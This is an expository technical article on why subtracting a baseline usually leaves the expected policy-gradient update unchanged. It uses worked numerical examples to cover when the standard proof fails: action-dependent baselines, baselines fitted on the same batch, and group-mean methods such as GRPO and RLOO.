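# When baselines change the expected policy-gradient update

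## Why subtracting a baseline normally leaves the expected gradient unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that rates the outcome (the reward), and changes its behaviour to make highly rated outcomes more likely. Policy-gradient methods are the reinforcement-learning algorithms that directly adjust the probabilities of actions. Among other uses, developers train large language models with them after the initial training on text.

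Most of these methods subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward, from the reward before using it. The difference is called the advantage. The usual justification is that subtracting the baseline makes the training signal less noisy without changing its average. The proof that the average stays the same takes four lines, but each line requires a condition, and several popular training algorithms violate at least one of these conditions.

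### Policy, score and REINFORCE

A policy is a probability distribution over actions, given the system's current situation, or state. For a language model, the state can be the prompt and the action the whole response. In tasks with many steps, the return (the sum of the rewards that follow an action) replaces the single reward. The argument below is the same whether it uses a single reward or a return.

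The policy depends on adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Write π(a) for the probability of action a in a given state, r(a) for its reward, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. The average reward is Σ π(a) r(a), summed over all actions, and its gradient is Σ r(a) ∇π(a). Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), however, the sum is also an average over actions that the policy itself produces:

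∇(average reward) = Σ π(a) · r(a) · ∇log π(a) = E[r · g]

The score of an action, g(a) = ∇log π(a), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. We can estimate the policy gradient by sampling an action and multiplying its reward by its score.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the method REINFORCE and included a baseline from the start. After each trial, his rule changes a parameter by α(r − b)g, where α is a learning rate and b is the baseline. The baseline must be independent of the sampled output, given the weights and the input, and α may depend only on the weights and the time. He proved that under these conditions the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected reward. If different parameters have different learning rates, the average update may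 not point exactly along the gradient, but its inner product with the gradient is never negative.

### The proof, line by line

With a baseline, the estimate is (r − b)g, and its average is E[r·g] − E[b·g]. The baseline is harmless if E[b·g] is zero. Fix a state and expand the average over actions:

E[b·g] = Σ π(a) · E[b | a] · g(a)

This line holds only if the actions come from the current policy. If an older copy of the policy generated the data, the older copy's probabilities would multiply the current policy's score.

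= E[b] · Σ π(a) · g(a)

Factoring the baseline b out of the sum over actions requires b to be independent of the action given the state. If b tends to be higher for some actions than for others, E[b | a] varies with a and has to stay inside the sum.

= E[b] · Σ ∇π(a)

Since g(a) is ∇π(a) divided by π(a), multiplying it by the sampling probability π(a) leaves ∇π(a), which sums to zero over all actions. If the score is also multiplied by a weight w(a), the sum becomes Σ w(a)∇π(a), which need not be zero. If that weight depends on the advantage, the baseline also changes the weight, so the expected update no longer separates into a reward term and a baseline term.

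= E[b] · ∇Σ π(a) = E[b] · ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities sum to one for every setting of the parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Any parameter change that makes one action more probable makes the others less probable by the same total amount, so giving every action the same reward produces an expected gradient of zero.

One exception is weighting by the exact importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. When the data come from another policy, multiplying each score by this ratio turns the generating policy's probabilities back into π(a), so the proof still holds. Han and Hu (2026) give this version for language models in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. It requires the generating policy to assign nonzero probability to every response the trained policy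 could produce.

Many baselines satisfy the independence condition. Williams's example is a running average of past rewards, which qualifies as long as it is computed without the current output or reward. A baseline may also differ from state to state, since the proof treats each state separately. In a batch, the baseline for one response can use the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt, because those rewards are independent of that response given the prompt, as Han and Hu point out.

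The proof covers only the average gradient estimate. Its result carries over to the average parameter update if each update is a fixed multiple of the estimate. But if the algorithm first caps the estimate at a maximum length, or divides it by a measure of its own size, the average update also depends on how individual estimates are spread around their mean. The baseline changes that spread, so it can change the average update even when it leaves the average estimate unchanged.

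### A right answer and a wrong one

In the smallest useful example, a policy chooses between a right answer with reward 1 and a wrong answer with reward 0. It chooses the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the logistic function of its single parameter θ. The score, the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen answer with respect to θ, is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one, as in Williams's two-action unit.

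With a baseline b, the gradient estimate is (1 − b)(1 − p) after a right answer and (0 − b)(−p) = bp after a wrong one. Its average is

p · (1 − b)(1 − p) + (1 − p) · bp = p(1 − p)

for every b. The variance is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)², which does contain b. Take p = 0.2, a policy that is usually wrong. With b = 0, one trial in five yields an estimate of 0.8 and the other four yield nothing. With b = 0.8, every trial yields exactly 0.16. The average is 0.16 in both cases, but the variance falls from 0.1024 to zero.

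| Baseline b (p = 0.2) | Estimate after a right answer | Estimate after a wrong answer | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.5184 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1024 |
| 0.2 (the mean reward) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Reducing this variance is the standard reason for using a baseline. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) connected baselines to control variates, an older method from statistical simulation. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a second quantity that has a known average and tends to rise and fall with the first, so that part of the noise cancels. In policy-gradient training, the second quantity is the baseline times the score, and the proof above shows that its average is zero. Greensmith and colleagues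 conclude that one may choose the baseline solely for its effect on variance.

The constant baseline that minimizes variance is usually not the mean reward. In the conference version of the work, Greensmith and colleagues show that it is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its score. Any other constant adds variance equal to the mean squared length of the score times the constant's squared distance from the optimum. In the two-answer example, the optimum is 1 − p, while the mean reward is p. Once p exceeds two thirds, subtracting the mean reward gives a noisier estimate than subtracting nothing. At p = 0.8, the variance is 0.0576 with the mean reward as baseline and 0.0064 without a baseline.

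The practical benefit of an optimal baseline is less certain. Greensmith and colleagues tested baselines on a decision problem with three states and found that the average value improved on no baseline, and the optimal baseline improved on the average value. Williams, citing earlier simulations by Dayan, saw only a slight gain in learning speed from using the optimal baseline instead of the mean reward. Han and Hu argue that the mean reward may be far from optimal for language models, because longer responses have larger scores and length tends to correlate with reward.

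### An identity for the cases where the proof fails

When the data come from another policy, or the score carries an extra weight, it helps to know how much of the update depends on the baseline. Let h be the weighted score, meaning the score times whatever factor the algorithm attaches to it, and take all averages over the data actually sampled. For any two random quantities, the average of the product is their covariance plus the product of their averages. So E[r·h] = Cov(r, h) + E[r]·E[h], and subtracting b·E[h] gives, for a fixed baseline,

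E[(r − b)·h] = Cov(r, h) + (E[r] − b) · E[h]

The left side, multiplied by the learning rate, is the expected update of an algorithm that applies its gradient linearly. The covariance on the right measures whether better-rewarded actions have scores pointing in a particular direction, and it does not change if every reward rises by the same amount. Han and Hu propose this covariance as the proper target of estimation when the importance ratios are not exact. The baseline appears only in the second term, where it is multiplied by E[h], the mean weighted score. A fixed baseline therefore leaves the expected update unchanged exactly when E[h] is zero, as the proof shows it is for unweighted scores and current data.

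If the mean weighted score E[h] is not zero, each unit added to b shifts the expected update by −E[h], regardless of which actions earned more. The expected update then includes a term that carries no information about the task. This term is zero when b equals the mean reward of the sampled data, so a baseline near the mean reward keeps it small as well as reducing noise.

Suppose, in the two-answer example, that an algorithm halves the weight on the score of every right answer. The weighted scores are now (1 − p)/2 and −p, and their mean is −p(1 − p)/2. By the identity, the expected update is p(1 − p)(1 + b)/2. This equals the true gradient when b = 1 and half of it when b = 0. When b = −1 the expected update is zero, and when b is below −1 the policy moves, on average, towards the wrong answer. The choice of b, which has no effect on the expected update in the textbook proof, therefore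 changes both its size and its direction here.

The identity assumes that b is fixed and that the weighted score h does not depend on it. A baseline that varies with the action adds the term −Cov(b, h), which can be nonzero even when the mean weighted score is zero. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the sign of the advantage determines which scores the algorithm drops, so changing the baseline can change h.

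### Expected gradient, expected update, final policy

"The baseline introduces no bias" can mean that it doesn't change the expected gradient, that it doesn't change the expected update, or that it doesn't change the final policy. The proof shows only that the expected gradient doesn't change.

When the update is nonlinear in the gradient estimate, a baseline can change the average update without changing the average gradient. As a crude example, suppose an algorithm moves θ by a fixed distance in the direction of the estimate's sign, regardless of its size. At p = 0.2 and b = 0.8, both possible estimates are positive, so every step increases θ. At b = −1, the estimate is positive after a right answer and negative after a wrong one, and wrong answers are four times as common. The average step is therefore −0.6 of the fixed distance, towards the wrong answer, although the average gradient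 is +0.16 in both cases.

Williams noticed that baselines with the same expected update can still lead to different final policies. With two actions whose rewards are always positive and b = 0, each update makes the sampled action more probable, even when it is the worse one. Learning then resembles a random walk that drifts towards the better action but can get stuck at either end, so it usually settles on the better action, but not always. If b lies between the two rewards, every update makes the better action more probable. Williams's theorem applies equally to both baselines, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

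Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, analyzed the same two-answer problem using natural policy gradient, which rescales the step according to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. In this problem the rescaling divides the estimate by p(1 − p), so θ rises on average by exactly the learning rate at each step, whatever the baseline. They proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the policy still has a positive probability of picking the wrong answer forever. Each wrong answer lowers θ by at least a fixed amount, which makes the next wrong answer more likely, and the chance of a correction shrinks so fast that the policy may never recover. They simulated b = −1 with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. From the smallest learning rate to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the wrong answer. With any fixed baseline strictly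 between 0 and 1, the policy is guaranteed to settle on the right answer.

The high variance of negative baselines does not explain why the choice of baseline affects which action a policy settles on. Chung and colleagues showed this with a three-action problem (rewards 1, 0.7 and 0). Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines at equal distances above and below the variance-minimising value produce equally noisy gradients. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some of the 15 with the lower one settled on a worse action. Some runs with the variance-minimising baseline failed too. Chung and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy generating its own data. A low baseline reinforces whatever the policy happened to try, so the policy tries it again and the alternatives drop out of the sample. The expected gradient describes only one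 step from one set of parameters. After that step, two runs with different baselines have different parameters and sample from different distributions.

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by proving convergence. Without a baseline, natural policy gradient with positive rewards has a positive probability of converging to an inferior action. With the policy's own expected reward as the baseline, it converges to the best action with probability one. The variance of the estimates is unbounded in both cases, so reduced variance cannot explain the improvement, and they attribute it to smaller updates instead. The guarantee requires the policy's exact expected reward and, when rewards are noisy, a learning rate tailored to it. These requirements cannot be met when training a language model.

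These failures are also most pronounced for natural policy gradient. For the plain gradient in the two-answer problem, Chung and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the right answer in probability. In their experiments, however, a negative baseline could still keep the policy near the wrong answer for a long time.

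## Baselines that depend on the action: Q-Prop and the 2018 audit of its successors

The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action, which limits how much noise the baseline can remove. A baseline that used the action as well as the state could predict much more of the return, because it could account for whether that action is better or worse than usual. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups built action-dependent baselines, added a term to cancel the resulting bias, and reported faster learning on simulated robots. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) reviewed the published code in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* and found that corrected, unbiased versions of these methods performed no better than ordinary state-dependent baselines.

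### The term that has to be added back

Suppose that in a given state the baseline is a function φ(a) of the sampled action. The subtracted term then has the average

E[φ(a) · g(a)] = Σ π(a) φ(a) g(a) = Σ φ(a) ∇π(a) = ∇E[φ(a)]

where the last gradient treats the function φ as fixed and varies only the policy. If φ is the same for every action, this is zero, as in the original proof. Otherwise it is itself a policy gradient, the one that the algorithm would follow if φ were the reward. Subtracting φ from the reward therefore subtracts that gradient from the expected update.

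In the two-answer example, let the baseline be c times the action's own reward, so that it equals c after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. The weight on the score becomes (1 − c)r, and the average estimate becomes (1 − c)p(1 − p). At c = 0.5 the average gradient is halved. At c = 1 every estimate is zero and the policy never changes, and above c = 1 the policy moves towards the wrong answer. The variance scales with (1 − c)², so someone who monitored only the variance would conclude that c = 1 was the best baseline.

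The repair is to add the missing gradient back:

estimate = (r − φ(a)) · g(a) + ∇E[φ(a)]

The first part is the sampled term, and the second is the correction term. In the example, the correction term is c·p(1 − p), so the average returns to p(1 − p) for every c, while the variance is still (1 − c)² times the original variance. At c = 1, every trial yields exactly the true gradient. But choosing c = 1 requires knowing the reward of both answers in advance, which makes sampling unnecessary.

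In practice φ comes from a critic, a neural network trained to predict the return that follows a given action in a given state. The true expected return is called the action value, Q(s, a). Where the critic is wrong, the correction term points in a wrong direction. The sampled term compensates on average because it contains the actual return minus the critic's prediction, but the two errors cancel only if both terms have the same weight.

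### Computing the correction, or avoiding it

If there are only a few possible actions, an algorithm can compute the correction term by summing over them. A simulated robot has continuous actions, such as the torques at its joints. Its policy is usually a Gaussian distribution around a mean action μ(s), which a neural network computes from the state.

*Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) uses a linear approximation of the critic around the mean action μ(s) as its baseline. The average of a linear function over the policy's actions is its value at the mean action, so the correction term is the slope of the critic at μ(s) multiplied by the gradient of μ(s) with respect to the parameters. Computing it requires no sampling of actions. Q-Prop can also scale the baseline by a factor that varies with the state. This adds no bias because the same factor multiplies the correction. The critic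 can learn from data from older policies, while the policy learns from fresh data. Gu and colleagues reported that Q-Prop needed substantially fewer samples than TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy).

A linear function can capture only part of how the return depends on the action. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Action-dependent Cont­rol Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity*, removed the restriction to linear functions. Their method applies when the policy produces an action by passing random noise through a differentiable function, as a Gaussian policy does with a = μ + σξ, where ξ is standard normal noise. The score with respect to μ is then (a − μ)/σ², and the identity behind their method becomes

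E[φ(a) · (a − μ)/σ²] = E[φ′(a)]

Raising μ slightly shifts every action by the same amount, so the average of φ changes by the average slope of φ. For any smooth φ, including a neural network, an algorithm can estimate that average slope from samples, usually with much less noise than when estimating the left side. When φ is linear, the slope is constant and the method reduces to Q-Prop's estimator.

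Liu and colleagues combined these "Stein control variates" with PPO. On Humanoid, a simulated human body learning to walk, the average reward across three runs after ten million steps was 3847 with a neural-network baseline of this kind and 2207 with an ordinary state-dependent one. They noted that the gradient estimate is unbiased only if φ is chosen independently of the current data. But in training they fitted φ to the same batch they used for the policy update, and they described the resulting bias as small.

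*Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) avoids the correction term. If the policy adds independent noise to each joint, the probability of the whole action is the product of the joints' probabilities, and its score is the sum of their scores. The baseline for joint i may then depend on the state and the other joints' actions, but not on joint i's own action. Because the joints' actions are independent given the state, the original proof applies to each joint separately, with the other joints' actions treated as part of the state.

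Wu and colleagues obtain all these baselines from one critic, either by averaging its prediction over the possible actions of joint i or by inserting that joint's mean action. They update the critic only after the policy step, so the baselines for each batch come from a critic that has not yet been fitted to that batch. On an artificial task of matching a target vector, the benefit over a state-dependent baseline grew with the number of action dimensions before levelling off. There was no difference with 12 dimensions, but learning took 136 iterations instead of 150 with 100 dimensions, and about 596 instead of 672 with 2000. They also reported consistently better learning curves on simulated locomotion and on opening a door with a robotic hand.

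### How much variance was there to remove?

Tucker and colleagues began by asking how much an ideal action-dependent baseline could achieve. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts:

total variance = V(state) + V(action) + V(future)

V(state) arises because a batch contains only some of the possible states. V(action) arises because only one action is sampled in each of those states, and V(future) because only one of many possible sequences of events follows that action. A baseline that depends on the current state and action affects only V(action). The ideal such baseline equals the expected return given the state and action, and it reduces V(action) to zero. A good state-dependent baseline already removes much of V(action), so an action-dependent baseline can remove at most what is left.

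The two-answer example has only one state, and the answer fully determines the reward, so all its variance is V(action). This makes it an unusually favourable case for action-dependent baselines. Tucker and colleagues measured the components of the variance in more realistic problems. They started with a point mass that has to reach a target in a plane within 100 steps, a problem simple enough to calculate most of the quantities from formulas. Using the expected return from each state as the baseline greatly reduced V(action). The remaining V(action) was much smaller than V(future), so removing it would barely have changed the total variance.

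They then trained policies with TRPO on Humanoid and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They estimated each part of the variance by repeatedly sampling actions and continuations from the same states. With the full return as the training signal, V(future) again dominated, and even an ideal action-dependent baseline would have reduced the variance only slightly.

The result was different with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a common technique that partly replaces the rewards observed later in an episode with a network's predictions. GAE lowers V(future) but adds some bias when the predictions are wrong. With GAE, an ideal action-dependent baseline would have reduced the total variance noticeably, but the baselines that Tucker and colleagues could train did not. Their learned state-dependent and action-dependent baselines gave about the same variance, and both were far noisier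 than the ideal versions. Errors in the learned functions added more variance than leaving the action out of the baseline did.

### Departures in the published code

These measurements conflicted with the published learning curves, so Tucker and colleagues went through the code line by line, method by method.

Practical policy-gradient code often standardizes the advantages: it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation σ, both computed from the batch. The Q-Prop code divided the sampled term by σ but left the correction term undivided. If σ is treated as a constant, the expected update becomes

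(1/σ) · (true gradient) + (1 − 1/σ) · (critic's gradient)

where the critic's gradient is the one the algorithm would follow if the critic's predictions were the rewards. The larger the spread of the sampled term, the more the update relies on the critic. To see the consequences, raise the reward for a right answer in the two-answer example from 1 to 10 and keep p = 0.2, so that the true gradient is 1.6.

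| Critic's prediction for the right and the wrong answer | σ | Neither term divided | Both terms divided | Only the sampled term divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 and 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 and 10 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

Dividing both terms changes the length of the average step but never its sign. If the critic is badly wrong, dividing only the sampled term can reverse the update. If the critic is roughly correct, it makes the update larger and less noisy.

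Tucker and colleagues compared the original Q-Prop code with a version that divided both terms, and with plain TRPO, using ten runs of each. On the robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the original code learned faster than the other two, and the corrected version performed about as well as TRPO, so the gain depended on the uneven division. On CartPole, a simple balancing task with discrete actions, all three performed almost identically.

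The code for interpolated policy gradient (IPG), a 2017 successor to Q-Prop by some of the same researchers, contained the same uneven division. The IPG paper had openly proposed weighting the two terms differently, accepting some bias to reduce variance. Tucker and colleagues calculated that multiplying the sampled term by a factor λ below 1 multiplies its contribution to the variance by about λ² when the critic is accurate, and adds a bias of (1 − λ) times the difference between the critic's gradient and the true one. But because of the uneven division by σ, the actual weight differed from the chosen one, and the setting described as unbiased was biased.

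One of two separate problems in the code for Stein control variates was that the network predicting returns from states fitted poorly. Liu and colleagues had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude compared with a state-dependent baseline. Their comparison used GAE, whose advantages already average zero if that network is accurate, so practitioners usually subtract no further baseline. Because the network was inaccurate, the advantages did not average zero, and almost any additional baseline would have helped. When Tucker and colleagues added a second state-dependent baseline, it reduced the variance about as much as the action-dependent one.

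The other problem, which Liu and colleagues had acknowledged, was that the baseline was fitted on the current batch. A flexible enough network can memorize the returns in the batch, which shrinks the sampled term towards zero regardless of how good the actions were. Tucker and colleagues reordered the code so that it updated the policy before refitting the baseline. Without this bias, the action-dependent baseline performed no better than a state-dependent one. The original, biased code performed best of all the variants on Humanoid, but the biased variants were unstable on HalfCheetah. Tucker and colleagues also tried estimating the correction term from a newly sampled action, which should have reduced the noise. Performance fell instead, and they attributed this to the baseline overfitting the actions in the batch.

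*Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl et al., 2018) introduced an action-dependent method called LAX, but the code for its continuous-control experiments contained two programming errors. One made LAX compute advantages differently from the method it was compared with. The other made the code report the variance of an estimator that neither method used. With both errors fixed, LAX did not improve on a state-dependent baseline in balancing an inverted pendulum. The paper's other experiments used separate code and were unaffected.

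Tucker and colleagues did not test the factorized baselines in their audit because Wu and colleagues had not released their code when the audit was submitted. The audit's variance measurements are still relevant to these baselines, because they also reduce only V(action). On tasks where V(future) dominates, they can remove as little of the total variance as the baselines the audit tested.

The audit covered a few simulated-robot tasks with five or ten runs per method, so it does not establish how action-dependent baselines perform elsewhere. Tucker and colleagues expected them to be more useful where a single action can decide the outcome, as when an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. The results also do not show that bias generally helps, since the same kind of bias that improved results on Humanoid destabilized training on HalfCheetah. But a biased update can learn faster than the unbiased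 one, and if the published formula is unbiased, researchers may credit the improvement to lower variance. They can check whether bias or lower variance caused the improvement by rerunning the same method with the bias removed, but not from a learning curve alone.

Tucker and colleagues also found an easier improvement. The benchmark episodes end after a fixed number of steps, so the expected return falls as the end approaches, but the networks usually used to predict it ignored the time remaining. They instead had the network predict an average reward per step, multiplied this by the discounted time left, and added a second learned term. TRPO with this change outperformed TRPO with an added state-dependent or action-dependent baseline on all three tasks they tried.

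### Action-dependent baselines since 2018

The audit did not dispute the mathematics of the estimators. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) still presents the Stein estimator as unbiased, which is correct for any baseline fixed before sampling the batch.

*Off-OAB* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extended factorized baselines to data from an older policy. It multiplies each joint's score by the exact importance ratio of the whole action, so the proof still holds for a baseline that depends only on the other joints. On six simulated-robot tasks, with five runs each, Off-OAB had the highest return of nine methods on four tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, its best average return was 7652, compared with 5096 for Wu and colleagues' method. On Hopper and Swimmer it came behind TD3, which trains its policy directly against a critic.

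These scores do not show that the whole update is unbiased. The proof uses the true action value, but the algorithm replaces it with a learned critic, and no sampled return corrects the critic's errors. The critic is also trained as if the next action will be the best available one, rather than the one the current policy would choose. The comparison between baselines is more informative, because all the variants share this critic. The action-dependent baseline learned faster than the state-dependent one, and it had the lowest gradient variance on the three tasks where Meng and colleagues measured it. This is compatible with the 2018 audit, because replacing the sampled return with a critic's prediction removes V(future), so V(action) makes up a larger share of the remaining noise.

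Wu and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both derived their optimal baselines by assuming that the scores of different joints are orthogonal, which roughly means that different parameters control different joints. *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback* (2026) drops this assumption. It proves that when several decisions share parameters, the action value no longer minimizes variance, and it gives a formula for the choice that does.

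In a language model, all decisions share parameters. If each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action, factorized baselines do not carry over directly, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. A widely used baseline is now the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, as in GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) returned to action-dependent baselines for training on problems with automatically checkable answers. Its critic predicts the expected reward for a prompt and, for each token, an advantage, which is how much that token raises or lowers the expected reward. The method forces the predicted advantages to average zero over the current policy's choices at every position.

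To compute the gradient for one token, ABC subtracts the predicted advantages of that token and all later ones from the reward. Only the current token's advantage needs a correction term, because each later advantage averages zero whatever came before it. ABC computes this term exactly by summing over the possible tokens. Subtracting the later advantages reduces V(future), the largest part of the noise in the 2018 measurements, which a baseline for the current action alone cannot reduce. In text generation, the chosen token determines the next state, so with a perfect critic the sampled term would be zero.

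Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter critic. Each policy update used fresh data, and the critic learned from a batch only after the policy had used it, which avoids the same-batch fitting found in the Stein code. After 100 policy updates, they reported results competitive with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. These updates used about 0.8 million responses, but the critic had already trained on about 8.2 million, so fewer updates did not mean less data overall. The advantage predictions explained less of the variation in reward for the larger models. Pan and colleagues suggest that larger models choose their tokens more predictably, which leaves less variation for an action-dependent baseline to remove.

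## Baselines fitted on the batch they are applied to

A baseline can depend on the action without taking it as an input. Most algorithms learn their baseline from observed rewards. If they use the same batch to update the policy, each sample's baseline contains part of that sample's own reward. The reward depends on the action, so the baseline does too, and it no longer factors out of the sum in the proof. The 2018 audit found this problem in the Stein code, where the baseline also took the action as an input. When the baseline takes only the state, fitting it on the update batch usually shrinks the gradient, by an amount that is easy to calculate in simple cases.

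### A value function that fits too well

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which introduced GAE, describes the extreme case. Its baseline is a value function, a neural network V(s) that predicts the return from state s. In each iteration, the algorithm collects a batch, computes the advantages with the value function from the previous iteration, updates the policy, and then refits the value function to the new batch. If it refitted first, a network flexible enough to memorize the batch would make every advantage zero, and the policy would not change. The algorithm also limits how far each refit can move the value function, to avoid overfitting to the latest batch.

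PPO makes several passes over each batch, so the same problem can arise within a single iteration. If the program computes the advantages once, before the first pass, the value function has not yet been fitted to the batch. If it recomputes them between passes with the updated value function, every pass after the first uses a baseline partly fitted to the sample's own return. For example, if a state occurs once in the batch and the value function moves halfway to the observed return in each pass, the advantage has its full size in the first pass, half of it in the second and a quarter in the third. Recomputing can still help for states that occur often, because their improved predictions come mostly from other samples.

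### How much of the gradient is lost

For a baseline fitted by least squares, the loss has an exact formula. Take n independent one-step samples, each with a state, an action and a reward, and fit the rewards with features that depend only on the state. Each prediction is a weighted sum of all the rewards in the batch:

b_i = Σ_j H_ij r_j

The weights H_ij depend on the states but not on the actions or rewards. The leverage of sample i, ℓ_i = H_ii, is the weight of its own reward in its prediction.

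Now multiply the baseline by the score and average over actions and rewards, holding the states fixed. The other samples' rewards are independent of action i, so their terms vanish as in the original proof. The sample's own reward remains:

E[b_i · g_i] = ℓ_i · E[r_i · g_i]

E[(r_i − b_i) · g_i] = (1 − ℓ_i) · E[r_i · g_i]

Fitting the baseline on the batch therefore multiplies each sample's expected gradient by one minus its leverage. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, and they sum to the number of coefficients in the fit if no feature is redundant. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 samples, each sample's expected gradient shrinks by 1% on average. With as many coefficients as samples, every leverage is 1 and the expected gradient is zero, as in the extreme case above.

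A sample's leverage can be far from the average. For example, if the baseline is a table of each state's mean reward, each sample from a state that occurs m times in the batch has leverage 1/m.

| Occurrences in the batch | Leverage of each sample | Fraction of the gradient kept | Total contribution, in single-sample gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1/98 | 97/98 | 97 instead of 98 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 instead of 2 |
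| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 instead of 1 |

Every state loses the equivalent of one sample. This barely affects a common state, but a state seen only once loses its entire gradient. Over many large batches, a state that occurs once per batch on average keeps about 37% of its gradient, because it sometimes occurs more than once.

Because the factor differs between states, it changes the update's direction as well as its length. For example, a batch might contain one common state that occurs 50 times and 50 rare states that occur once each. Suppose the gradient of expected reward with respect to a shared parameter is +1 per sample in the common state and −2 per sample in each rare state. The correct total is 50 − 100 = −50. With the table as baseline, the common state contributes 49 and the rare states contribute nothing, so the expected total is +49 and the parameter moves the wrong way. *Understanding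 Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that scale factors that differ between training problems preserve the direction of each problem's expected update but can change the direction of the sum.

The fix is to predict each reward from the other samples only. For least squares this requires no refitting, because dividing r_i − b_i by 1 − ℓ_i gives exactly the difference that a fit without sample i would have produced. When the leverage ℓ_i is 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because the rest of the batch does not determine that prediction. The algorithm must then use a baseline from elsewhere, such as the previous value function, or split the batch in two and apply the baseline fitted on each half to the other half.

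The formula requires independent one-step samples. In a task with many steps, samples from the same episode have returns that share later rewards. Earlier actions also affect which states come later, so the weights H_ij can depend on the actions. The loss then can't be described by a single factor for each sample, but computing the advantages with the old value function still avoids the problem.

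### Group mean and leave-one-out

GRPO and similar methods have no value function. Their baseline is the average reward of G responses to the same prompt. This is the same as a table of state means in which each prompt is a state that occurs exactly G times. Every response has a leverage of 1/G, so the expected gradient of every prompt is multiplied by (G − 1)/G. This factor is 1/2 for groups of two, 7/8 for groups of eight and 63/64 for groups of 64.

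RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead compares each response with the average of the other responses. If one response out of four is right, the group-mean baseline gives it an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The leave-one-out baseline gives 1 and −1/3. All four advantages are larger by the factor 4/3, and the same relation holds for any rewards:

r_i − (mean of all G) = (G − 1)/G · (r_i − mean of the others)

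In the two-answer example with p = 0.2 and groups of two, only groups with one right and one wrong answer produce an update, and these make up 32% of all groups. Subtracting the group mean gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, so the gradient estimate from each such group is (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2)/2 = 0.25. Multiplying by 0.32 gives an expected gradient of 0.08, half the true value of 0.16. The leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −1, which double the expected gradient to the true value.

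*ViRA* (2026) finds that RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which keeps the group mean but drops the division by the standard deviation, differ only by the constant factor (G − 1)/G. Han and Hu call them practically equivalent because the learning rate can absorb this factor. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the baseline's dependence on the batch as technically a bias but "luckily not too problematic". Original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the constant. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that standardizing the leave-one-out advantages yields exactly GRPO's advantages.

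*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, agrees with the algebra when it tells readers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". The guide correctly says that leaving each response out of its own baseline makes the baseline unbiased, but for groups of equal size, multiplying the learning rate by G/(G − 1) has the same effect on a plain gradient step.

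Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why the group mean works well as a substitute for a value function. They show that GRPO's gradient estimate is a U-statistic, a class of estimators that average a function over combinations of samples. Apart from the factor (G − 1)/G, the group-mean estimate equals the average of

½ · (r_i − r_j) · (g_i − g_j)

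over all pairs of responses to the prompt. The expected value is the covariance between reward and score, the first term of the identity in the introduction. Zhou and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, the estimate becomes equivalent to that of an algorithm with access to the policy's true value function. They also derive an optimal group size that depends on the training data and the model architecture but not on the number of training iterations.

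### Tasks with several turns

In some tasks, a model works over several turns, such as by revising a program after seeing test results, and it may receive a reward after each turn. The effect of the group mean then depends on which rewards the algorithm averages.

One option is to give every turn the same advantage, which is the attempt's total reward minus the group's average total. Each attempt's own total has a weight of 1/G in that average, so the expected update is still scaled by (G − 1)/G at every turn.

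*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) nevertheless calls this advantage biased after the first turn. The true advantage compares the rewards still to come with their expected value in the current state. The group-based estimate instead includes rewards from earlier turns and subtracts the expected return from the start. Both are errors in the advantage, but neither depends on the current action once the history is fixed. They add noise but, like an ordinary baseline, leave the expected gradient unchanged.

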